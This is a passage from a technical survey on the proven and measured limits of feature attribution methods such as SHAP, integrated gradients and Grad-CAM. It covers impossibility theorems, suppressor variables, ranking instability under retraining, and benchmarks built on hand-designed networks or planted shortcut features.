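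A map that isn't reliable enough to trust alone can also be useful if researchers test every suspicious region with an edit experiment, as they did with the laterality markers. A false alarm then takes an afternoon to rule out, but a shortcut that the map fails to highlight is never tested. A method used this way should therefore be judged above all by how many shortcuts it misses.

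## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

A proof can cover every attribution method with certain properties, including methods nobody has invented yet. If its assumptions hold for the models people train, it can rule out some uses of attribution maps without any experiment.

### Completeness and linearity

The best-known result starts from two axioms that designers of attribution methods usually present as strengths. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a reference distribution $\mu$:

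$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} A_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

For integrated gradients, $\mu$ is usually a single reference input. For SHAP, it is usually the training data.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of linearity that applies to models that add up separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. It requires feature $j$ to get the same score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

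Together the axioms leave no freedom for these additive models. Taken alone, $f_j$ has only one feature, so completeness assigns the entire difference to it:

$$A_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j)$$

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms. The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness. For logical OR, its scores added up to 0 although the output had risen by 1.

### Opposite models with the same map

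Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, and the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Consider two models that use only income, rescaled so that the applicant's income is 1 and the reference income is 0. Between 0.8 and 1.2, model P outputs $x$ and model Q outputs $2 - x$. Both output −1 at the reference income and change linearly from there to 0.8.

| | Model P | Model Q |
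|---|---|---|
| Output at the reference (0) | −1 | −1 |
| Output for the applicant (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of income under any complete method | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of a slightly higher income | output rises | output falls |

The applicant cannot tell from a score of 2 which model the bank uses. Conversely, if we change P's output at the reference from −1 to 5, the score drops from 2 to −4, although P behaves exactly as before near the applicant.

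Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any behaviour near $x$ and any score, they construct a model with that behaviour and that score. The model ignores all the other features, so those features score 0 and the whole map is the same for both behaviours.

They state the consequence as a hypothesis test. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models that behave in one way near $x$ (the null hypothesis) and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the models that behave in another. A test $h$ takes the map $A(f)$ and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity and sensitivity are its worst-case success rates on the two sets:

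$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(A(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(A(f))$$

The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every test that uses only its map,

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

No test based on the map can guarantee more than random guessing. The proof takes one model from each set, both with the same map $A$. A test that rejects with probability $h(A)$ when given that map has specificity at most $1 - h(A)$ and sensitivity at most $h(A)$, so the two add up to at most 1. Ignoring the map and rejecting at random with probability $\tau$ already achieves a sum of 1, since its sensitivity is $\tau$ and its specificity is $1 - \tau$.

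The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around $x$ and that the reference distribution puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near $x$ with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of moderately sized neural networks.

The result contradicts common ways of reading an attribution map. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The Shapley values alone cannot guarantee that conclusion, though the theorem does not show that it was false.

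### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce pairs of models like P and Q. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways. First, they consider the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and for a range of reference distributions, the sign of any complete and linear score gives the wrong direction for 25% to 50% of these models.

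Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction of the response, and whether they identified the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Three simpler methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets: gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

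The results on tabular data are a serious warning to anyone who uses SHAP to advise loan applicants. The image results matter less for finding shortcuts, because the experiments tested small changes to single pixels. Someone who checks a heatmap to see whether a model relies on a timestamp wants to know how removing that whole region would change the output.

Sometimes the theorem does not even apply to such a question. If the reference is the same image without the timestamp, the comparison with the reference is what the user wants to know, and the theorem's first assumption fails. A complete method then gives the correct total effect of removing the timestamp, but how it divides this total among the timestamp's pixels is still a matter of convention.

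The theorem does not apply to methods that lack one of the axioms it assumes. The gradient is one such method, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The theorem also does not apply to sufficiently simple models. For a linear model, all the common methods recover the behaviour exactly.

A third way out is to query the model directly. Suppose that the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and that we want to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues try $n$ random values of the feature and call the model sensitive if any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

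$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries detect a sensitive model at least 92% of the time. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, reaching over 90% sensitivity is calculated to take roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct queries work well for testing a suspected shortcut but cannot search a whole image for unsuspected ones. Complete and linear methods still fail under the same limit on how fast the output can change.

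*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to other methods. The paper starts with all the models a user considers possible and keeps those that make the observed prediction at $x$. An explanation counts as informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could label other points. The gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny change near $x$ can give a function any gradient there without changing its predictions on other data points. SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any size. Collecting explanations for any finite number of inputs does not help.

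Both methods become informative once the models are simple enough. For the gradient, this means a limit on how steep and how curved the function can be, and for SHAP, a limit on the depth of the tree. This is consistent with the gradient's success for sufficiently small changes, because without a limit on curvature nobody knows how small the changes must be. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplementing explanations with information about the model's stability. Their definition of "informative" is demanding, since a map could correctly explain one prediction and still reveal nothing about others. But it suits auditors, who examine a few maps to judge what a model will do with new patients.

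### A feature the model needs that says nothing about the label

A different set of proofs concerns suppressor variables. Let the label $z$ be 1 or −1, let $d$ be noise that is independent of $z$, and let the two features be

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly. Predicting the label from $x_2$ alone is no better than guessing. At the input (3, 2), the noise is 2 and the label is 1. The table gives each method's scores, with (0, 0) as the reference for methods that need one.

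| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients, LRP | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, missing features filled in from the reference | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, expected output given the known features | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row assumes that $d$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. When only $x_1 = 3$ is known, the expected output is 0.64, and learning $x_2$ raises it to 1, so $x_2$ gets some of the credit.

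The methods that disagreed about the logical OR mostly agree here because the model is a sum of the one-feature functions $x_1$ and $-x_2$. Any method that satisfies completeness and linearity must therefore return 3 and −2 with this reference. A method that never gives credit to a suppressor has to violate one of these two axioms.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the scores for a more general case, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. If the correlation is $c$ and the standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best model gives the features weights in the ratio

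$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. The measures that give it zero all use the correlations in the training data as well as the model. One of them is the covariance in the last row of the table, known as the Pattern method.

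### Whether the suppressor belongs on the map

Haufe and colleagues call the requirement that these methods violate the statistical association property:

$$A_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ is statistically associated with } y$$

where $y$ is the label. They regard it as necessary for most uses of attribution, including quality control and scientific discovery.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, show how attribution scores can mislead when a model uses sex only to correct a blood marker, much as age can correct a blood pressure reading. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex, or may know that it isn't and reject a sound model.

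The reply is that the model does rely on $x_2$. If the sensor for $x_2$ failed and returned 0, the output at (3, 2) would rise from 1 to 3, so an engineer has good reason to want $x_2$ on the map.

A parallel dispute about Shapley values concerns how to fill in missing features. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued against using the expected output given the known features, because it confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to the alternative because it combines feature values that never occur together, and so evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on whether the attributions should be true to the model or to the data. But neither choice resolves the dispute over suppressors, since $x_2$ in the suppressor example gets a non-zero score either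 way.

The reply that the model relies on $x_2$ is correct as a claim about faithfulness, and Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging. But their warning about interpretation still holds. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a network may subtract a watermark as a suppressor, and that attribution maps alone cannot distinguish this from using the watermark as a shortcut.

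The association property also has a problem with features that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads (logical XOR). Neither flip alone is associated with the label, although together they determine it. Taken literally, the property means that a map should highlight neither flip. *XAI-TRIS* avoids this by also accepting features that are related to the label "by construction", which researchers can check only if they made the data themselves.

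### Benchmarks for statistical association

Wilming, Budding and colleagues turned the property into a benchmark. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the label appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the label, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. All the images contained correlated noise.

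In one experiment with linear classifiers, each attribution method was scored by how well it ranked the pixels with signal above the rest, using the AUC (0.5 is chance). At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but the median AUC stayed around 0.6 for LIME and for permutation importance, which measures the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled. SHAP and LRP had moderate scores, and Pattern and a few related methods came close to 1.

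These numbers measure whether maps highlight informative pixels, not whether they show what the classifier relies on. Wilming and colleagues point out that in this linear setting, the covariance between each pixel and the label is enough for an optimal score. Computing that covariance doesn't require a classifier, so a map can score optimally without depending on the model. LRP and permutation importance assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal. The benchmark counts this as an error, but it may accurately describe a classifier that works by subtracting the distractor. A benchmark for faithfulness could have compared the maps with the classifiers' weights, which in a linear model show directly how the output depends on each pixel.

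*XAI-TRIS* extends the approach to harder tasks. Its networks classify images of 64 by 64 pixels by the T-shaped and L-shaped blocks they contain, and each dataset has 40,000 images. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, each shape has a fixed position.
- In the multiplicative task, the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
- In the third task, the shape moves and rotates.
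- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background).

The background is random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape carries information about the noise inside it and can act as a suppressor. The study tested 16 methods on three types of classifier. One of its scores is the share of total attribution that falls on the shapes.

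Scores were lower on smoothed noise than on random noise in most cases. With smoothed noise, the edge filter beat attribution methods on the moving shapes, even though the two types of network tested there were 99.5% and 100% accurate. It also beat nearly all the methods on the XOR task with the same noise. No method was best in every test, and classifiers with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

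*XAI-TRIS* attributes the drop in scores on smoothed noise to suppressors. This is plausible, but in three of the four tasks the researchers also gave the shapes less weight against smoothed noise than against random noise (0.375 instead of 0.575 for the moving shapes). The XOR task gives the cleanest comparison because it alone used the same weight (0.1) for both. Even there, a lower score does not show that a map is unfaithful, because the network may rely on nearby background pixels to cancel the noise.

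Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to remove suppressors from the map without losing the connection to the model. Their method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model near the input by a linear function with weights $w$. It then scores each feature by its covariance with that function's output, giving more weight to training data near the input. In one of their examples, the features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier uses the sign of

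$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

For $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 3$, the input is (4, −1, 3) and the gradient of $f$ is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor $x_3$ has the same absolute score as $x_2$. The noise $d$ enters the three features with signs +, − and +, so the covariance of $x_3$ with the linear function is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. PatternLocal therefore gives $x_3$ a score of zero.

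It consistently outperformed the other methods on *XAI-TRIS*. Gjølbye and colleagues call it faithful because it uses the model's local behaviour instead of the true label. It therefore depends on the model, unlike a map of correlations with the label. But the model's output still changes when $x_3$ changes, so it is wrong to read the method's zeros as showing that the model does not rely on a feature.

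### Why rankings of correlated features change with retraining

Features can also be correlated because they carry the same information, and a model may then rely on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on ranking such features by importance. They start from an overall score $\varphi_j(f)$ for each feature $j$ in each model $f$, such as the average size of its SHAP values, and consider three properties of a ranking:

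- It is faithful to a model if $j$ ranks above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" does not refer to the completeness axiom here, and "faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the scores, whether or not the scores match what the model relies on. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

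Their theorem assumes what they call the Rashomon property: for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores $j$ above $k$ and another that scores $k$ above $j$. Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model that scores $k$ higher. But to be faithful to that model, it would have to put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

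The argument applies to any attribution method, and would apply even to a perfect measure of reliance, because the models themselves differ.

Caraker and colleagues checked their work in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The formalization contains 305 theorems and lemmas, most of them short, and 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. Writing the proofs in Lean exposed two contradictions in the original axioms.

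The main question is therefore when the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that any correlation between two features is enough if training is random and has no built-in preference among features. Their argument works when the two features are interchangeable in the data, although one step, that exact ties almost never occur, has only an informal proof. Each order is equally likely for such features, so a single model's ranking of them is a matter of chance. But the claim does not hold for every correlation. Suppose the label depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.1 with it. With plenty of data, any sensible training procedure will produce models that always rank $x_1$ first.

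Some of their numerical predictions depend on the additional axioms, and Lean cannot check whether those axioms describe real models. For gradient boosting, which trains many decision trees in sequence, they derive that a model uses the dominant feature of a correlated group $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times as often as the others, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This ratio is 5.26 at $\rho = 0.9$, but in their experiments it was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees, so they describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

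Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, some pairs of features swapped order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. They give the example of a lender that must tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. If income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, the stated reason may depend on the random seed.

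Their solution is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces the flip rate to below 1% and reports ties between interchangeable features. The average describes what this kind of training tends to produce, but it may not describe the model a lender uses, which could rely entirely on one of the two features. The theorem still allows a faithful and complete ranking of that one model's features, and an auditor judging that model doesn't need the ranking to stay the same after retraining.

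## Tests on networks whose decision rule is known by construction

Researchers can prove that an attribution method sometimes goes wrong, but a proof can't establish how well the method performs on a particular network. They can measure this performance on networks they have built themselves by setting the weights by hand or cutting some of the connections before making any maps.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built small networks with known decision rules that read strings of letters. For the task of detecting certain pairs, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b", Hao built one network that counts letters and one that moves between a fixed set of states. The two classify every string identically, but their attribution maps were very different. Hao then repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. The best possible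 order removes 42.7% of a string on average, and a random order removes 96.1%. The order given by integrated gradients removed 47.5% on the counting network, which is close to the best, but 94.9% on the other. A good result on one network may therefore not carry over to another that behaves in the same way, and nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network uses.

### Why designing the data is not enough

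Designing only the data and training a network on it is easier. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and assumes that the trained network's decision regions match the shapes, because the backgrounds do not predict the class. But a network could recognise a square from one corner, and a map that highlighted only that corner would then be right.

Zhang and colleagues show that a network can ignore an object that identifies the class. They trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. Either object was enough to identify the class, and the network reached 100% accuracy. When they showed it the objects separately, accuracy stayed at 100% for the edge objects but fell to 50%, the level of guessing, for the central ones. Training on two images is an extreme case, but a benchmark that required both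 objects to appear on the attribution map would have penalised a faithful method.

### A network that counts colours

AttributionLab, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, therefore designs the network together with the data. Each image has patches of several colours on a uniform background, and the network reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. Its building block is the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. To recognise a whole number $N$, it combines

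$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\bigr), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

The first function is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $N = 5$, an input of 5 gives $1 - 0 = 1$, and an input of 6 gives $1 - 1 = 0$. A colour consists of three whole numbers, so three such detectors identify it. Later layers add up the matching pixels. Each patch pixel counts equally, for the class if it has the target colour and against it if it belongs to another patch.

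Zhang and colleagues combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the $F_1$-score, and set 0.5 as the minimum passing score. The results depended heavily on the settings.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values | If the sign of the scores is ignored | If positive and negative scores are tested separately |
| LIME | With image segments from SAM, a pretrained segmentation model | With segments from the older Felzenszwalb algorithm |
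| Integrated gradients and occlusion | With the true background colour as the reference | With black as the reference |
| Grad-CAM | If only positive contributions count, against a blurred ground truth | Cannot show negative contributions |

The background colour was (20, 20, 20), which is nearly black, so a small error in the reference was enough to make integrated gradients fail. The method's pass with the true background as the reference is weaker evidence than it seems. Integrated gradients multiply by $x_i - x_i'$, which is zero wherever the image equals the reference, so the method cannot mark a background pixel, whatever the network computes. Photographs rarely have a single background colour that could serve as the reference.

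The benchmark can also be used to evaluate other tests of attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues built a second version of the network that responds erratically to any colour it was not designed for, as trained networks may do with unfamiliar inputs. They ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer, and also by three common tests that alter pixels. Insertion adds pixels in order of their scores, deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N checks whether the scores of random groups of pixels match the effect of altering those groups. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and the correct one.

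| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Responds erratically to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Insertion became worthless on the erratic network. Even on the well-behaved one, no test reproduced the correct ranking.

### Testing one behaviour at a time

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts software unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, to attribution methods. Its tests on tabular data use hand-built networks that each have one behaviour, such as an interaction between features. Its image and text tests use trained networks, whose behaviour is not guaranteed by construction.

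In the conflict unit, a feature $x$ contributes to the output unless a switch $c$ cancels it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which usually lowers a patient's predicted risk but means little after a fever-reducing drug. Suppose that $x = 2$, its weight is 3 and the switch is on ($c = 1$). The output is 0, but it would be 6 with the switch off. Lee and colleagues define the expected scores by setting first $c$ and then $x$ to zero:

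$$A_c = f(2, 1) - f(2, 0) = 0 - 6 = -6, \qquad A_x = f(2, 0) - f(0, 0) = 6 - 0 = 6$$

In the hand-built network, the switch pushes the unit that carries $x$ below zero, where the ReLU is flat and the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients and gradient times input therefore give both features a score of 0. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over both orders in which the features can be added. Adding $x$ before $c$ contributes 6 and adding it after $c$ contributes nothing, so the Shapley value of $x$ is 3.

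| | Score of $x$ | Score of $c$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 6 | −6 | |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Shapley values | 3 | −3 | 9 |

The measured results had the same order. Shapley values estimated by sampling had the lowest average error on the unit's test data, 0.055, compared with 0.175 for integrated gradients and gradient times input.

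However, the expected scores depend on removing $c$ first. Lee and colleagues remove $x$ first in their interaction unit, and doing the same in the conflict unit gives $f(2,1) - f(0,1) = 0$ for $x$ and $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ for $c$. Integrated gradients would then be perfect and Shapley values wrong. Removing $c$ first has a practical advantage, since two zeros hide a conflict that a doctor would want to know about. But that argument is about what is useful to know, and the network's rule does not determine which order to use.

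Another unit has a similar problem. It is meant to detect methods that give a score of zero to a feature whose value of zero matters, such as a heart rate of zero. But the expected score is the change in output when the feature is set to zero. If the feature is already zero, the output doesn't change, so the expected score is also zero and a method that makes the error gets full marks on that feature.

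Another unit has an abrupt change of slope, so a tiny change to the input can greatly alter the map while barely changing the output. Lee and colleagues have no ground truth for this unit and measure only how much the map changes. For gradient times input, this was 1.9 on the hand-built networks and 96.6 on trained ones. Sampled Shapley values were much steadier, at 0.8 and 1.0. These figures don't measure faithfulness, because a steady map can still be wrong.

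The clearest success of *XAI-Units* was exposing a fault in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. In one unit, some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. The softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, cancels such additions, so these features should get a score of zero. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this error to Captum. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the raw scores and then normalising the result, but Captum normalised only when a user explained the probabilities. Explaining the raw scores reduced the error to 0.99, and normalising the result as well reduced it to 0. On trained networks, the default version had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark without hand-built networks would probably have missed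 the fault.

### Image regions that cannot affect the output

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) keep the weights of trained image classifiers and change only the connections. Their DiFull test arranges four images in a 2 × 2 grid and passes each one separately through the layers that detect visual patterns. Each image then gets its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns patterns into class scores. The head for the top-left image has no connection to the other three images, so any importance a map assigns to them is an error. The bottom-right image belongs to the same class as the top-left one, so the test can detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

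The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the connected image. An evenly spread map would score 25%. Rao and colleagues also applied each method at several depths of the network, treating everything before the chosen layer as preprocessing.

| Method | Applied at the input | Applied at the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
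| Occlusion | Good | Slightly worse |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Better, but also marks the disconnected image of the same class |
| RISE, which averages outputs over random masks | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM's error follows from its formula. Suppose one activation map is 1 in the top-left and bottom-right quarters and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient is 1 in the top-left quarter and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM multiplies the activation map by the average gradient over the whole layer, which is 0.25. Both active quarters therefore get 0.25, although only the top-left one is connected to the output. Multiplying gradient and activation at each position would have given them 1 and 0. The error matters in practice if a network relies on an object in one place and a similar object appears in another.

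The gradient methods pass because a severed connection always has a gradient of zero, so passing does not show that they find the right pixels within the connected image. Rao and colleagues also ran an older test with ordinary connections, in which the whole grid can influence every class score. At the input, gradient methods placed positive attribution outside the correct image almost as often as inside it. Those attributions could still be correct, because the network may use a dog in one corner as evidence for a similar breed in another.

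Comparing methods at the same depth removed some apparent differences between them. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network. At that depth, integrated gradients and gradient times input located the correct image about as well as Grad-CAM did in the older test.

LRP scores almost perfectly on DiFull, but Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make LRP assign high attribution to pixels with no influence. They regard passing DiFull as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

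### When the rule is known and the scores are disputed

When a rule is a logical OR and both features are true, either feature alone is enough, so it is unclear whether a map should highlight one or both. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, treat these as separate standards. Under the minimal standard, a map must highlight a smallest set of features that determines the class. Under the maximal standard, it must highlight every feature that carries relevant information. Scores of 1 and 0 for the two features meet the minimal standard but fail the maximal one.

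Schwenke and Atzmueller generated data from AND, OR and XOR rules and added features irrelevant to the rule. They trained networks on these data and based their main results on those with 100% accuracy. A method made an error if it ranked a relevant feature below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. None of the 14 methods consistently avoided such errors. Integrated gradients did best, with errors in 26% of examples by the minimal standard and 22% of relevant features missed by the maximal standard. For the worst method, a version of LRP for transformers, the figures were 53% and 44%.

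Even these figures depend on how negative scores are interpreted. A negative score could mean evidence against the class, no relevance, or the same kind of relevance as a positive score. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried all three interpretations and kept, for each method, the one that gave the fewest errors by the minimal standard, so the comparison is generous to the methods. Integrated gradients did best with the signs removed, while KernelSHAP, another way to estimate Shapley values, did best with negative scores set to zero.

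Some of the errors may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods. A trained network outputs a number, and a feature that is irrelevant to the rule can shift that number slightly without changing the predicted class. A map that gives such a feature a small score is faithful to the network, though not to the rule.

Hand-setting the network removes this doubt but not the dispute. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls Shapley values misleading because they can rank logically irrelevant features above relevant ones. In this literature, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any number of true-or-false features from three upwards, some function gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero score. A small function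 of this kind is

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR NOT } x_3)$$

At the input (0, 0, 0), $x_1 = 0$ alone guarantees the output of 0, so the other two features are irrelevant. If each unknown feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values for the expected output are −0.417 for $x_1$, −0.042 for $x_2$ and 0.083 for $x_3$. Feature $x_3$ gets a positive score because, before $x_1$ is known, learning that $x_3 = 0$ raises the expected output from 0.375 to 0.5.

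Both results are correct. The logical definition concerns what guarantees the prediction, and the Shapley value measures how each feature shifts the expected output on average. Sarpong and Commey would want a benchmark to specify which definition it uses. Otherwise, it may count a difference in definitions as an error. DiFull largely avoids this problem because a feature with no connection to the output deserves no credit under either definition.

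### What a failure and a pass are worth

Designers of attribution methods usually present them as suitable for a whole class of networks $\mathcal{F}$. Zhang and colleagues express this claim as

$$M\bigl(A(f), f\bigr) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $M$ measures faithfulness and $\gamma$ is the pass mark. One network below the mark refutes the claim. A pass on one network leaves all the others open. This is why a failure on a hand-built network counts against a method more than a pass counts for it, provided that the expected scores are not in dispute.

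It is harder to judge how much a failure matters for ordinary networks, because the failure may depend on unusual weights. One of Hao's networks decides whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s. LRP often gave a score of zero to every letter in an opening stretch with equal numbers of both, although each letter affects the count. Hao varied a constant that controls how fully the network's internal gates open. Raising it from 6 to 12 increased accuracy only from 99.8% to 100%, but increased the share of strings with the fault from 6.5% to 99.8%. Because the fault's frequency depended so heavily on a setting that barely affected accuracy, it is a poor guide to how often the fault would appear after training.

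*XAI-Units* allows a direct comparison of hand-built and trained networks. In the conflict unit, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 on hand-built networks to 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the conflict over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. In the interaction unit, the error rose from 0 to 0.084. Part of that rise may come from trained networks that had not learned the rule exactly.

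AttributionLab has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small standard image classifier, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained network. The same concern applies to *Tracr* (2023), a tool that compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. According to its documentation, compiled models are always simpler than real ones, and some methods may depend on properties that only real models have. A method could therefore fail on a compiled model and still work on a trained one.

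*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a technique that converts compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. This makes the test more realistic, but researchers have to check that the converted network still follows the original program.

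## Image and genetic models trained on planted features

Hand-built networks have known rules but unusual weights. To get ordinary weights, researchers can train a network normally on data that contains a planted feature. They then need to show that the network uses this feature, because a trained network can ignore a feature even when it identifies the class.

### Accuracy that only the planted feature can explain

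Zhou and colleagues obtain this guarantee by making everything else in the data a poor predictor of the label, as in their example of X-rays labelled "cancer" or "healthy".

The first step is to relabel the images at random. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. Consider a classifier that uses only the natural content of the images and predicts the original labels with accuracy $q$. The flips have nothing to do with the images, so its accuracy on the new labels is

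$$q\,r + (1 - q)(1 - r) \;\le\; p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

The second step is to add a timestamp to every image whose new label is "cancer", so that the timestamp predicts the new label perfectly. The third step is to train a network on these images and measure its accuracy on held-out ones. If the network's expected accuracy exceeds $p^*$, it must be using the timestamp, because nothing else in the images could raise its accuracy above that limit.

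With $r = 0.6$, a classifier that recognises every tumour gets only 60% of the new labels right. One that was 80% accurate on the original labels gets $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$. A network that reaches 95% must therefore use the timestamp. With $r = 0.5$, any classifier that uses only the natural content is right half the time.

On a small test set, a network could beat $p^*$ by luck. If the limit is 60%, a network that ignores the timestamp has a 13% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 images right. But on 200 images with $r = 0.5$, the chance of reaching 95% by luck is about $10^{-44}$.

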